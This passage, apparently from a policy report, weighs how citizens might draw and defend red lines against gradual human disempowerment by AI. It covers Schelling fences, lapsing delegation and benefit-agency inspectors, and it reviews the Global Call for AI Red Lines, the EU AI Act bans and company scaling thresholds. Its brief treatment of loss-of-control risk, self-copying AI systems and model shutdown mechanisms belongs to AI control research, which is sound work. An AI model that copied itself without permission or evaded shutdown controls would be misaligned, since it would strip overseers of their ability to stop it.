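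McAdams called the experimental support for his theory indirect, because none of the experiments involved law. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, a later paper on the same idea, describes it as exceedingly difficult to test outside the laboratory. So there is little direct evidence that writing down a limit makes citizens more likely to defend it.

McAdams also explains why one line may work better than ten. If many people recommend each of three systems of measurement, one more recommendation changes nothing unless it stands out from the rest. Law often stands out because it comes from the state, which speaks for the public in a way that private groups do not. Campaigners have to make their line stand out themselves. If a dozen groups each publish a different list of limits on AI, none may stand out, like the many crossroads on Schelling's map.

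### Rules, standards and fences

Lawyers distinguish *rules*, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from *standards*, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content a court decides afterwards. Kaplow mainly compares the effort they take. A good rule takes a lot of effort to work out, but only once, whereas every driver and every court has to work out again what a standard requires. Rules therefore take less effort overall when they govern things that happen often.

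Rules also help citizens coordinate because people can judge an act on the day it happens. If a law requires "meaningful human control" over benefit decisions, claimants must wait for a judge to say what that means, and by then it may be too late to undo the harm, as with Hungary's retired judges.

The usual objection to rules is that they prohibit some harmless acts and permit some harmful ones. A standard can avoid both mistakes, but only if the people who apply it agree. Kaplow also points out that a rule need not be simple. For example, most of the precise rules in a tax code would be useless for rallying a crowd.

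Somebody still has to decide where on a slope to put the rule. Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He might sensibly accept five pills and give the money to charity. But he would then be slightly less opposed to murder, and might be happy to take five more. His best plan is to set a limit of five pills at the start and give his most valued possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a *Schelling fence*.

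Another of his examples is closer to Weingast's game. A country has fifty-one small religions, each with 1 per cent of the population, and the other 49 per cent are atheists who hate religion. A Zoroastrian who dislikes Taoists might not object when the government bans them, or when it bans the Sikhs and then the Jains. If the banned groups no longer have a stake in the outcome, the atheists now outnumber the remaining religions by 49 to 48, and those religions can no longer protect themselves. The best place for the fence was before the first ban, even though a fence seemed least important then.

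Alexander doesn't think every exception leads to disaster. Several European countries have banned Holocaust denial for years without going on to ban unpopular opinions in general, probably because everyone can see where the exception ends.

He only briefly mentions the boring kind of slippery slope, in which giving up one thing can remove the ability to refuse the next. His example is a government that monitors all communications, so nobody can secretly organise against a coup. This kind may be the most important for gradual disempowerment. It suggests that the first lines should protect whatever people would need to resist later, including courts, elections and private conversation.

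### Four designs

The table compares four ways of drawing a line around human influence. The wordings are this reference's own, as are the calculations that follow.

| Design | Possible wording | Who would see a breach | How a government might evade it | Who could respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions reserved to humans | "Only a human may sentence a prisoner, vote on a law, order a killing or launch a nuclear weapon." | The public, in courts and parliaments, but few people in an army | Have a human approve whatever the software proposes | Lawyers, legislators, soldiers and foreign governments |
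| A threshold on an index | "If the index of human influence falls below 70, no ministry may automate further decisions." | Anyone who reads the published figure | Change how it calculates the index | Opposition parties and voters |
| Delegation that lapses | "Software may decide benefit claims until 1 March 2031, and after that only if parliament votes to renew." | Anyone who knows the date | Renew out of habit, or let the alternative disappear | Courts, staff and voters |
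| Independent monitors | "If the inspector finds that officials no longer check refusals, she must announce it within a week, and refusals must stop." | The inspector, then everyone | Appoint a friendly inspector or keep her out | Courts, staff and claimants |

Reserving a function for humans works best where they already perform it in public. If software cast a legislator's vote, other members would notice immediately. But a legislator who always votes as her AI adviser suggests would break no rule, and it is hard to see how any rule could stop her.

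Even when a military rule is clear, citizens may find it very hard to see whether it is being followed. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whose computers showed in September 1983 that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. He correctly judged it a false alarm, which had been triggered by satellites detecting sunlight on clouds. A rule that only humans may launch nuclear weapons would keep someone like Petrov in place, but citizens could not tell whether their government was following it.

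Foreign governments have more reason than citizens to look for breaches of this line, and better means of finding them. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might want its adversaries to keep humans in charge of their weapons, because weapons outside human control could be worse than weapons under a hostile general. So foreign governments, rather than citizens, might be the ones to respond to a breach.

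A numerical threshold can apply early, while citizens still have leverage, and a statistics office can publish the number on a fixed date. But someone has to decide what to count and how to weight it. Suppose an index starts at 100 and is a weighted average of two measures. Workers' share of national income falls by 1 point a year, and the share of official decisions that humans make falls by 9. If the income measure has three-quarters of the weight, the index takes ten years to reach 70. If it has one-quarter, the index passes 70 in the fifth year. In the earlier example of declining leverage, a joint challenge had a 35 per cent chance of succeeding in year 5 and a 10 per cent chance in year 10, so a minister who controlled the weights could delay the crossing until a challenge had little chance of success.

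No theory yet shows which number would be right. Fujimoto and Benz think researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment before they can detect it, even within the armed forces. The number could be somewhat arbitrary and still work, as 50 per cent does in elections, but only if people treated crossing it as a sign that others were ready to act. If the line were 70, few people would protest because a statistics office had revised a figure from 69.8 to 70.3.

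If the software's legal authority expired on a fixed date, that date would work like the election calendar in Fearon's model. Citizens would need to agree only that the software must stop on that date unless parliament renews its authority. If it kept running without a renewal vote, everyone who knew the date would know that the government had broken the law.

England applied this design to its army. The Declaration of Rights forbade a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and from 1689 Parliament usually gave that consent for about a year at a time. Parliament still has to renew the legal basis of Britain's armed forces at least every five years. The army has continued ever since, but no king could maintain it for long without Parliament's renewed consent.

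Renewal can become a habit. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979, and most Americans have probably never heard of it. By year 8, members of parliament might also feel they had no choice about the benefits agency, because nobody else could pay the claims.

One remedy would be to make the agency work without the software for a week before each vote on the delegation. If the votes were held every four years, the exercise would take up about 0.5 per cent of the agency's working days, although the agency would also have to keep enough trained staff. If the staff could not pay people on time, everyone would learn this while there was still a little time to hire more. The failure would be a public signal about what matters most, which is whether people could still take the work back.

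Monitors are useful when ordinary people cannot see a breach. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons from warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will behave dangerously. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because research that could be used for weapons can also serve peaceful purposes, and software presents the same difficulty.

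Inspectors of the benefits agency could avoid part of this difficulty by testing the officials instead of the software. Suppose officials who check their files properly catch nine errors in ten. If an inspector slipped twenty wrong recommendations into their work, these officials would miss at least ten in fewer than one in 100,000 tests. An office that missed ten would therefore almost certainly not be checking properly, and most people could understand that without knowing anything about AI.

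But the government might choose a friendly inspector, as autocrats do with election observers. Several rival inspectors would be harder to capture, but if they disagreed, citizens would not know which verdict other citizens were following. Having opposing parties jointly choose a single inspector might be a reasonable compromise.

### A line about prison

The first design could be applied to decisions to imprison someone, which most people would hesitate to leave to a machine. A first attempt might be: "No person may be imprisoned by a decision that no named human has made."

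The rule is short, and a prisoner's lawyer can check whether it was followed by asking for a name, but the word "made" is a weakness. If a judge signs 400 prison sentences a day that software has recommended, each one carries her name, and the government can claim that she made every decision. The rule therefore depends on a standard for what counts as making a decision.

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported a case of this kind of nominal approval. It said doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account.

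A scandal in the American mortgage industry offers a more encouraging example. In 2010 it emerged that an employee of GMAC Mortgage had been signing about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, many of them sworn statements about files he had not read. Other companies turned out to have similar practices, and in 2012 five mortgage companies agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Careless signing became a clear violation partly because the signers had sworn to something specific that was false.

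The second wording borrows this idea: "Nobody may be put in prison, or kept there past the date when the law lets them leave, unless a named judge has heard them face to face, has given reasons in open court, and has sworn that she reached her decision before seeing any recommendation from software. No judge may imprison more than ten people in a day."

| Case | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
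| Software sends people to prison and no judge signs anything | Breach | Breach |
| A judge signs 400 recommended sentences a day | No breach | Breach |
| A judge hears ten people a day, decides, and then finds that the software agrees | No breach | No breach |
| Software gets a release date wrong and a prisoner stays for months longer | Unclear | Breach |
| Software orders someone to stay at home with an electronic tag | No breach | No breach |
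| After a riot, a judge hears and imprisons thirty people in one night | No breach | Breach |

Something like the release-date case reportedly happened in Arizona. In 2021 whistleblowers told KJZZ, a Phoenix radio station, that the state prison department's software could not calculate release dates under a law passed two years earlier, and that hundreds of prisoners who might have qualified for early release were still in prison. No official had decided that they should stay, and hardly anyone outside the prisons could have noticed.

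The second wording is better at catching nominal approval, but it can't catch all of it. A judge might secretly look at the recommendation first. She would then have lied under oath, and the court's computer records might show it, so her accusers would have a simple question to settle. She might also hear each prisoner for two minutes without paying attention. No wording can force a judge to think, though the limit of ten a day removes the excuse of having no time.

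The response could begin with very few people. A lawyer would notice that her client had not received a hearing. A prison officer could refuse to admit anyone who arrived without a judge's order. In countries with *habeas corpus*, a court can require a jailer to justify holding a prisoner. These ways to resist require little sacrifice, which matters because, by the earlier arithmetic of small steps, nobody has much reason to start an uprising over a small violation.

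One wrongly held burglar would probably not bring out a crowd, however clear the breach, because most people don't expect to go to prison and some want burglars jailed faster. The better argument for this line is that a government facing a joint challenge may want to lock up the people who started it. If a judge must hear each of them first, judges keep some of the leverage that soldiers had in Seoul, and even people who will never commit a burglary have an interest in that.

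### Where people already agree

A line would be easier to establish where most people already object to the same thing. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults what role AI should play in various activities. Around seven in ten said it should play no role at all in advising people about their faith in God, and around six in ten said the same about making decisions on how to govern the country. Most accepted a role for it in forecasting the weather and developing medicines.

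Most people also accepted a role for AI in identifying criminal suspects, and about 70 per cent accepted one in looking for fraud in claims for government benefits. So the public seems to object to machines that govern but not to machines that help officials with paperwork. The benefits agency went from using machines for paperwork to letting them govern in ten years, and Pew's respondents would not clearly have rejected any of the steps, except perhaps the last.

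Pew's survey, like the October 2026 poll on human control of AI, measured what people say before they have to give anything up. Someone who wants no AI in government might feel differently if AI halved her wait for a passport.

Even so, published surveys may help create common knowledge. A voter who dislikes software writing laws might assume that everyone else is happy with it. If she reads that 60 per cent of people agree with her, and knows that they can read it too, she has more reason to speak up. But 60 per cent is well short of the level of opposition to Yoon's decree, and the other 40 per cent may include many of the people a challenge would need.

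### Objections to drawing lines

The political scientist Dan Altman's research on how states take territory from each other is discouraging for anyone who relies on a line. A state that wants land usually seizes a piece small enough that the owner would rather lose it than go to war, a move known as a *fait accompli*, instead of making threats. Altman counted 112 such seizures since 1918, and only 13 cases in which a public threat made the owner hand territory over. He has also argued that rivals look for gaps in each other's red lines. During the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949, the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways without firing on anyone, and the Western powers flew supplies in instead of forcing their way through.

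A government could treat a line on AI in the same way. It might leave the courts alone but let software run immigration detention, on the theory that detention is not prison. Or it might go exactly as far as the line allows.

A line drawn well before the harm limits the second tactic. If citizens in the earlier example will resist the fifth of the twelve small steps, a government that stops just short of it has taken only a third of what they stood to lose, and they are still strong enough to defend the rest. The first tactic is harder to counter because nobody can list every gap in advance. Letting delegation lapse on a set date is a better counter, since the expiry applies to whatever software the government is using by then, including for purposes nobody foresaw. But this works only if the law covers all official uses of AI, and officials would then argue about what counts as AI.

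Some people worry that a bright line implies permission for everything short of it. They are probably partly right, because a focal point draws attention away from other places. If the law bars software from imprisoning anyone, a minister may feel freer to let it deport people or take away their children. Courts could still apply a broader standard to cases short of the line, such as a requirement that official decisions be fair. Citizens would then have a clear line to protest over, as well as the protection of a vaguer standard that lawyers argue about. Repealing the vaguer standard because the clear line exists would be a mistake.

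Clear rules will also forbid some things that do no harm. After the riots in England in August 2011, courts sat through the night, and a judge limited to ten prisoners would have had to send people home or find another judge. An exception for emergencies would help, but rulers can abuse exceptions, as presidents who evade term limits have shown. It would be safer to make any exception as visible as the line itself, for example by letting the limit rise to thirty for three days if parliament votes for it. If the vote is public and the end date is known, people can still tell when a government has gone too far.

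The strongest objection is that today's voters may be wrong about what machines should do. An AI judge might one day be fairer than a human one, and the specimen would then keep people in worse courts because of an outdated fear. In 1865 Britain required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every steam vehicle on the road, and Parliament did not exempt light vehicles from having someone walk ahead until 1896.

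People must be able to change a line, but nobody will risk much to defend one that a government can change quickly. Buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model need stability for the same reason. In Sweden, parliament must vote for a change to the fundamental laws twice, with an election in between. This gives voters time to notice the change and a chance to remove the government before the change takes effect. The same rule in Hungary would have delayed the 2011 constitution until after the 2014 election, which Fidesz won.

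## How the AI red lines drawn so far have held

No AI red line has the protection Sweden gives its fundamental laws. Companies can rewrite their own limits whenever they choose, most international declarations have no legal force, and the EU has already amended the law that contains its bans. Several of these lines have been tested. Outsiders sometimes helped defend them, but more often the party that had promised to respect a line also decided what it meant.

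### An agreement by the end of 2026

On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Gillian Hadfield, who developed the model of classification institutions with Weingast. *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders* (Armangau, 2025) reported that members of the European Parliament had joined too.

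The campaign offers ten examples of red lines, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on building systems that copy themselves without permission. It doesn't endorse any particular line, and it leaves the wording to scientists and diplomats. This made it easier to sign. The signatories include Z.ai, a Chinese company that builds advanced AI, and PauseAI, which campaigns to stop companies from building it. But people who agree that there should be lines have not yet agreed on one, and a government could cross any of the ten without breaking a promise.

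To meet their deadline, the organisers suggested that the General Assembly pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or that a group of willing governments announce they were starting them. As of early December 2026, neither seems to have happened. But the organisers have held six workshops in five countries, and report that the same six dangers came up every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children.

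The closest thing to an agreement came on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting on AI safety. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, among them Britain, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. The developers promised to install mechanisms that can shut down their models, "including during training and internal use", but did not say what would make them use these mechanisms. A company could keep its promise without ever using its shutdown mechanism, and outsiders would have no way of knowing whether it worked.

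The French Center for AI Safety, which helps to run the Global Call, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, points out that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Macron has since suggested that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market. That would let governments deny market access to companies that refuse, but so far it is only a suggestion.

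Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had asked for more in September. He wanted the countries that host AI companies, and those in their supply chains, to unite around "agreed red lines" (Euronews, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity*, 2026). A week later he called on companies to limit their use of AI to build better AI until research had made this safe. He also wanted an independent body with full access to investigate serious incidents. But Türk was addressing the Human Rights Council, which can't bind states (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

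On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a "principles-based" framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", as The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports. The campaigners had wanted clear prohibitions rather than principles, and had wanted them by the end of 2026, about a year sooner.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

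At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China did not sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did (The Straits Times, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*).

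Around 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed vaguer texts at the earlier summits. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. If she is right, the more clearly drafters write a line, the fewer governments will sign it. Tension between the United States and its European allies also discouraged some countries from endorsing the text, so the wording may not explain the whole drop in endorsements.

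Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement about autonomous weapons to start by 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed this at a conference in Geneva in November, but the countries there agreed only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028. The talks require consensus, so any country can block a result. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States and claimed that some armies already use drones that can strike targets independently.

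Defenders of this kind of diplomacy can fairly reply that limits on weapons take time to become effective. In the 1990s the same convention produced only weak rules on landmines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and they agreed on a ban in 1997. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect that year, and its members did not finish destroying their declared stockpiles until 2023. The seven countries that failed in Geneva could also invite willing governments to negotiate elsewhere.

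Red lines can also weaken over time. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared an invasion. They had kept to it for years while that was easy. A slow treaty also suits landmines better than AI, because if people are losing their leverage, a line that takes 26 years to gain full force may come too late.

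### What the EU forbids

The EU's AI Act has the advantage of being law. Article 5 has banned eight uses of AI since February 2025, and an amending law adds two more from 2 December 2026. A company that breaks these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The second column of the table is this reference's own judgement.

| Banned use, in brief | Would the people affected notice? |
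|---|---|
| Manipulating people in ways that seriously harm them | Rarely |
| Exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty in ways that seriously harm them | Sometimes, or a relative might |
| Scoring people on their behaviour and treating them unfairly as a result | They would notice the treatment but not the score |
| Predicting from a personal profile alone that someone will commit a crime | Perhaps, if a lawyer asked why the police came |
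| Harvesting faces from the internet or cameras to build a recognition database | Almost never |
| Reading people's emotions at work or school | Yes, if somebody told them about the system |
| Inferring race, religion, politics or sexuality from someone's body | Almost never |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions | They would see the cameras but not the software |
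| Making intimate images of people without their consent (from December 2026) | Yes, once the images spread |
| Making child sexual abuse material (from December 2026) | Police and websites would usually find it first |

Most of these bans therefore depend on regulators, journalists or whistleblowers to discover a breach. As of early December 2026, no regulator seems to have announced a fine under Article 5. Regulators could not impose such fines until August 2025, and several governments were late in deciding who would impose them. The lack of fines could mean that companies are obeying the law or that nobody is checking.

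An early test came in March 2025, when Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned events, including Pride marches. Many lawyers thought this broke Article 5 of the EU AI Act. But the relevant ban covers only "real-time" identification, and Hungary's police could argue that they would compare photographs afterwards. Whether the government had broken the ban therefore depended on how quickly the software identified people.

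The record crowd that marched in June didn't need to settle this to agree that the government was trying to ban Pride. The police later said they would not punish people for attending, so the citizens who resisted got a result before any EU institution had ruled. But they were defending their right to assemble, and probably few came because of the AI Act.

Even when a violation is widely known, regulators may be unable to reach the violator, as with the American company Clearview AI. Clearview collected billions of photographs from the internet to sell facial recognition to police. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it a total of about €90 million under older privacy law. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and was not subject to EU rules, and regulators have struggled to collect the money.

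The new ban on intimate images has the most encouraging history. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of women to undress them and post the results publicly. Women complained in public, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and British and European regulators opened investigations. X restricted the feature within weeks, and EU legislators then added the ban to Article 5.

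This is close to what Weingast's theory predicts for a clear violation. Everyone could see the images, hardly anyone would defend them, there was one company to blame, and most people lost nothing when X restricted the feature. People discovered this line when they saw it crossed, and the law came afterwards.

### Two companies and their thresholds

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Anthropic had already gone further in 2023, when it said in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough.

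The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping while others raced ahead would not help anyone. Anthropic also argued that testing was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

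Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber attacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The 2023 version ruled out further development of any model that was still Critical after OpenAI had applied safeguards. The 2025 version, which the Global Call for AI Red Lines cites as an example of a red line in practice, requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection.

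On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, would reach the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, and two days later it began releasing the model. OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

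OpenAI may well have kept to its own wording, since the framework lets development continue once the safeguards are good enough. The threshold did lead OpenAI to delay some work and limit access. But anyone who thought "Critical" meant that OpenAI would stop was mistaken, and could not have shown that the safeguards fell short. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, puts the burden on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that they will not cross a line, but in this case OpenAI both made the demonstration and decided whether it was convincing.

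The defence of both companies is that they were learning. They wrote their first policies when nobody had much experience of measuring dangerous capabilities, and rules written without that experience may be bad ones. A blanket halt could also have kept Astra from people who use such models to find and fix flaws before attackers do. Anthropic's point about immature tests is a good example of learning, because a threshold that nobody can measure is a poor line to defend.

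Anthropic's point about competitors is different, because it knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing means falling behind. Keeping the promise seems to have become a bigger sacrifice since then. A company may have good reasons to break a promise at that point, but people who relied on it have learned that it holds only while the company has little to lose by keeping it.

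There is some evidence that these companies will restrain themselves without a fixed rule. Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training in August and September, as described earlier. However, each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume. Outsiders have little evidence yet about whether a revised policy would pass a harder test, which is preventing a company from doing something it badly wanted to do.

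Citizens played no part in enforcing either threshold. Both companies publish their policies, so people could read the changes, but those who objected had no vote. They could cancel their subscriptions, but only a large number of cancellations would matter, and most users have probably never heard of a Preparedness Framework.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused to drop two other limits, which were in its contract with the Pentagon. The contract, worth up to $200 million, barred the military from using Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the AI for any lawful purpose and threatened to punish Anthropic if it did not agree by 27 February.

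Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's AI is not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight. He also said that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered data about people into a detailed picture of their lives. The Pentagon said that it had no plans for either use, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. The point about suppliers has some merit, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei.

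Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and some early rulings favored the company while others favored the government.

Outsiders did take sides this time. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to uphold the same limits, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Anthropic's app, Claude, became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline, and many users accused it of opportunism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement contained the same two limits. He soon admitted that he had rushed it, and he added clearer wording against surveillance.

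The public pressure probably improved OpenAI's contract, but it didn't protect Anthropic, which kept its limits and lost a customer. Anthropic's position resembled that of a lone challenger in Weingast's game, who suffers for resisting while the ruler carries on. OpenAI was something like the game's beneficiary, since it gained from its rival's punishment, although Altman said he had asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms.

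This case drew a public response that the thresholds did not, probably because the issue was easier to understand. People have opinions about killer robots and government spying, and the Pentagon had set a public deadline, so people were watching on the same day. The public was able to defend the wording of a contract, but it may never learn whether the military follows it, because few people outside the Pentagon and its suppliers can tell what the military does with the software on classified networks.

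### Lines against losing human influence

Nearly all of these lines aim to prevent catastrophe or misuse. A line against the loss of human influence would instead keep a decision in human hands even if a machine could make it well and nobody misused the machine. The table applies this test, which was devised for this report.

| Line | Main purpose | Does it reserve a decision for humans? |
|---|---|---|
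| American and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | Preventing catastrophe | Yes, the decision to use them |
| Military AI declaration (2026) | Safer use of AI in war | No, it affirms that humans are responsible, but software could still choose |
| Paris declaration (2026) | Preventing catastrophe and misuse | No, although people could switch a model off |
| The EU's ten banned uses (2025 and 2026) | Preventing misuse | One does in part, for predicting crime |
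| Anthropic's promise to pause (2023, dropped in 2026) | Preventing catastrophe | No |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber attacks (2023, revised in 2025) | Preventing catastrophe | No |
| Anthropic's limits on military use (2026) | Preventing misuse and accidents | One of the two does, for killing |

Three of the seven red lines reserve a decision for humans, and all three decisions concern killing or policing. Two of these lines rest partly on doubts about the technology. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping were concerned about accidental war when they agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because AI isn't reliable enough yet, so his objection would no longer apply if AI became reliable.

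The red line on mass surveillance may do more to preserve human influence than the table suggests. It protects the private conversation people need to organise against a government, though it doesn't reserve any decision for humans.

None of the seven would have stopped the benefits agency at any point in its ten years. The Global Call for AI Red Lines has the same gap. It lists mass unemployment among the dangers of AI, but none of its ten example lines concerns work, and the only two that reserve decisions for humans are about nuclear launches and lethal weapons. Its organisers look for limits that every government already accepts. This is a sensible way to get an agreement, but it rules out limits on anything many governments are eager to do, such as using software to clear a backlog of claims.

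Officials have begun to describe the wider problem. Guterres said in November that power was moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* reports that Türk has proposed something closer to a red line, with governments denying AI systems legal personality and keeping identifiable humans responsible for what AI agents do. Idaho and Utah already have laws against granting AI legal personhood. Such a law would keep software from owning a company or suing in its own name, but it would not stop a company's human owners from letting software run it.

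Ordinary laws that nobody calls red lines come closer to protecting human influence. The EU's limited right not to face serious decisions made by machines alone covers far more of daily life than Article 5 does. Since August 2025, Illinois has banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, reserving both for licensed professionals. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional, not software, to make any decision to refuse health insurance coverage on medical grounds. There are surely other such laws, but no one seems to have made a full list.

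The AI Act also has rules that would cover the benefits agency directly, requiring effective human oversight of systems that decide who gets public benefits. The overseers must be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the amending law that banned fake intimate images postponed them until December 2027 because companies and governments said they were not ready. The delay took away nothing people already had, and it caused no outcry like the one over Grok.

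California's law draws a modest line of this kind. It requires the professional who refuses a claim to consider the patient's own medical history, so an insurer whose doctors signed refusals in bulk would be breaking the law. A patient could ask who made the decision and complain to the state if no person had. But her refusal letter wouldn't show how long the doctor spent on her file, and she would have no reason to think that thousands of other patients had received the same letter.
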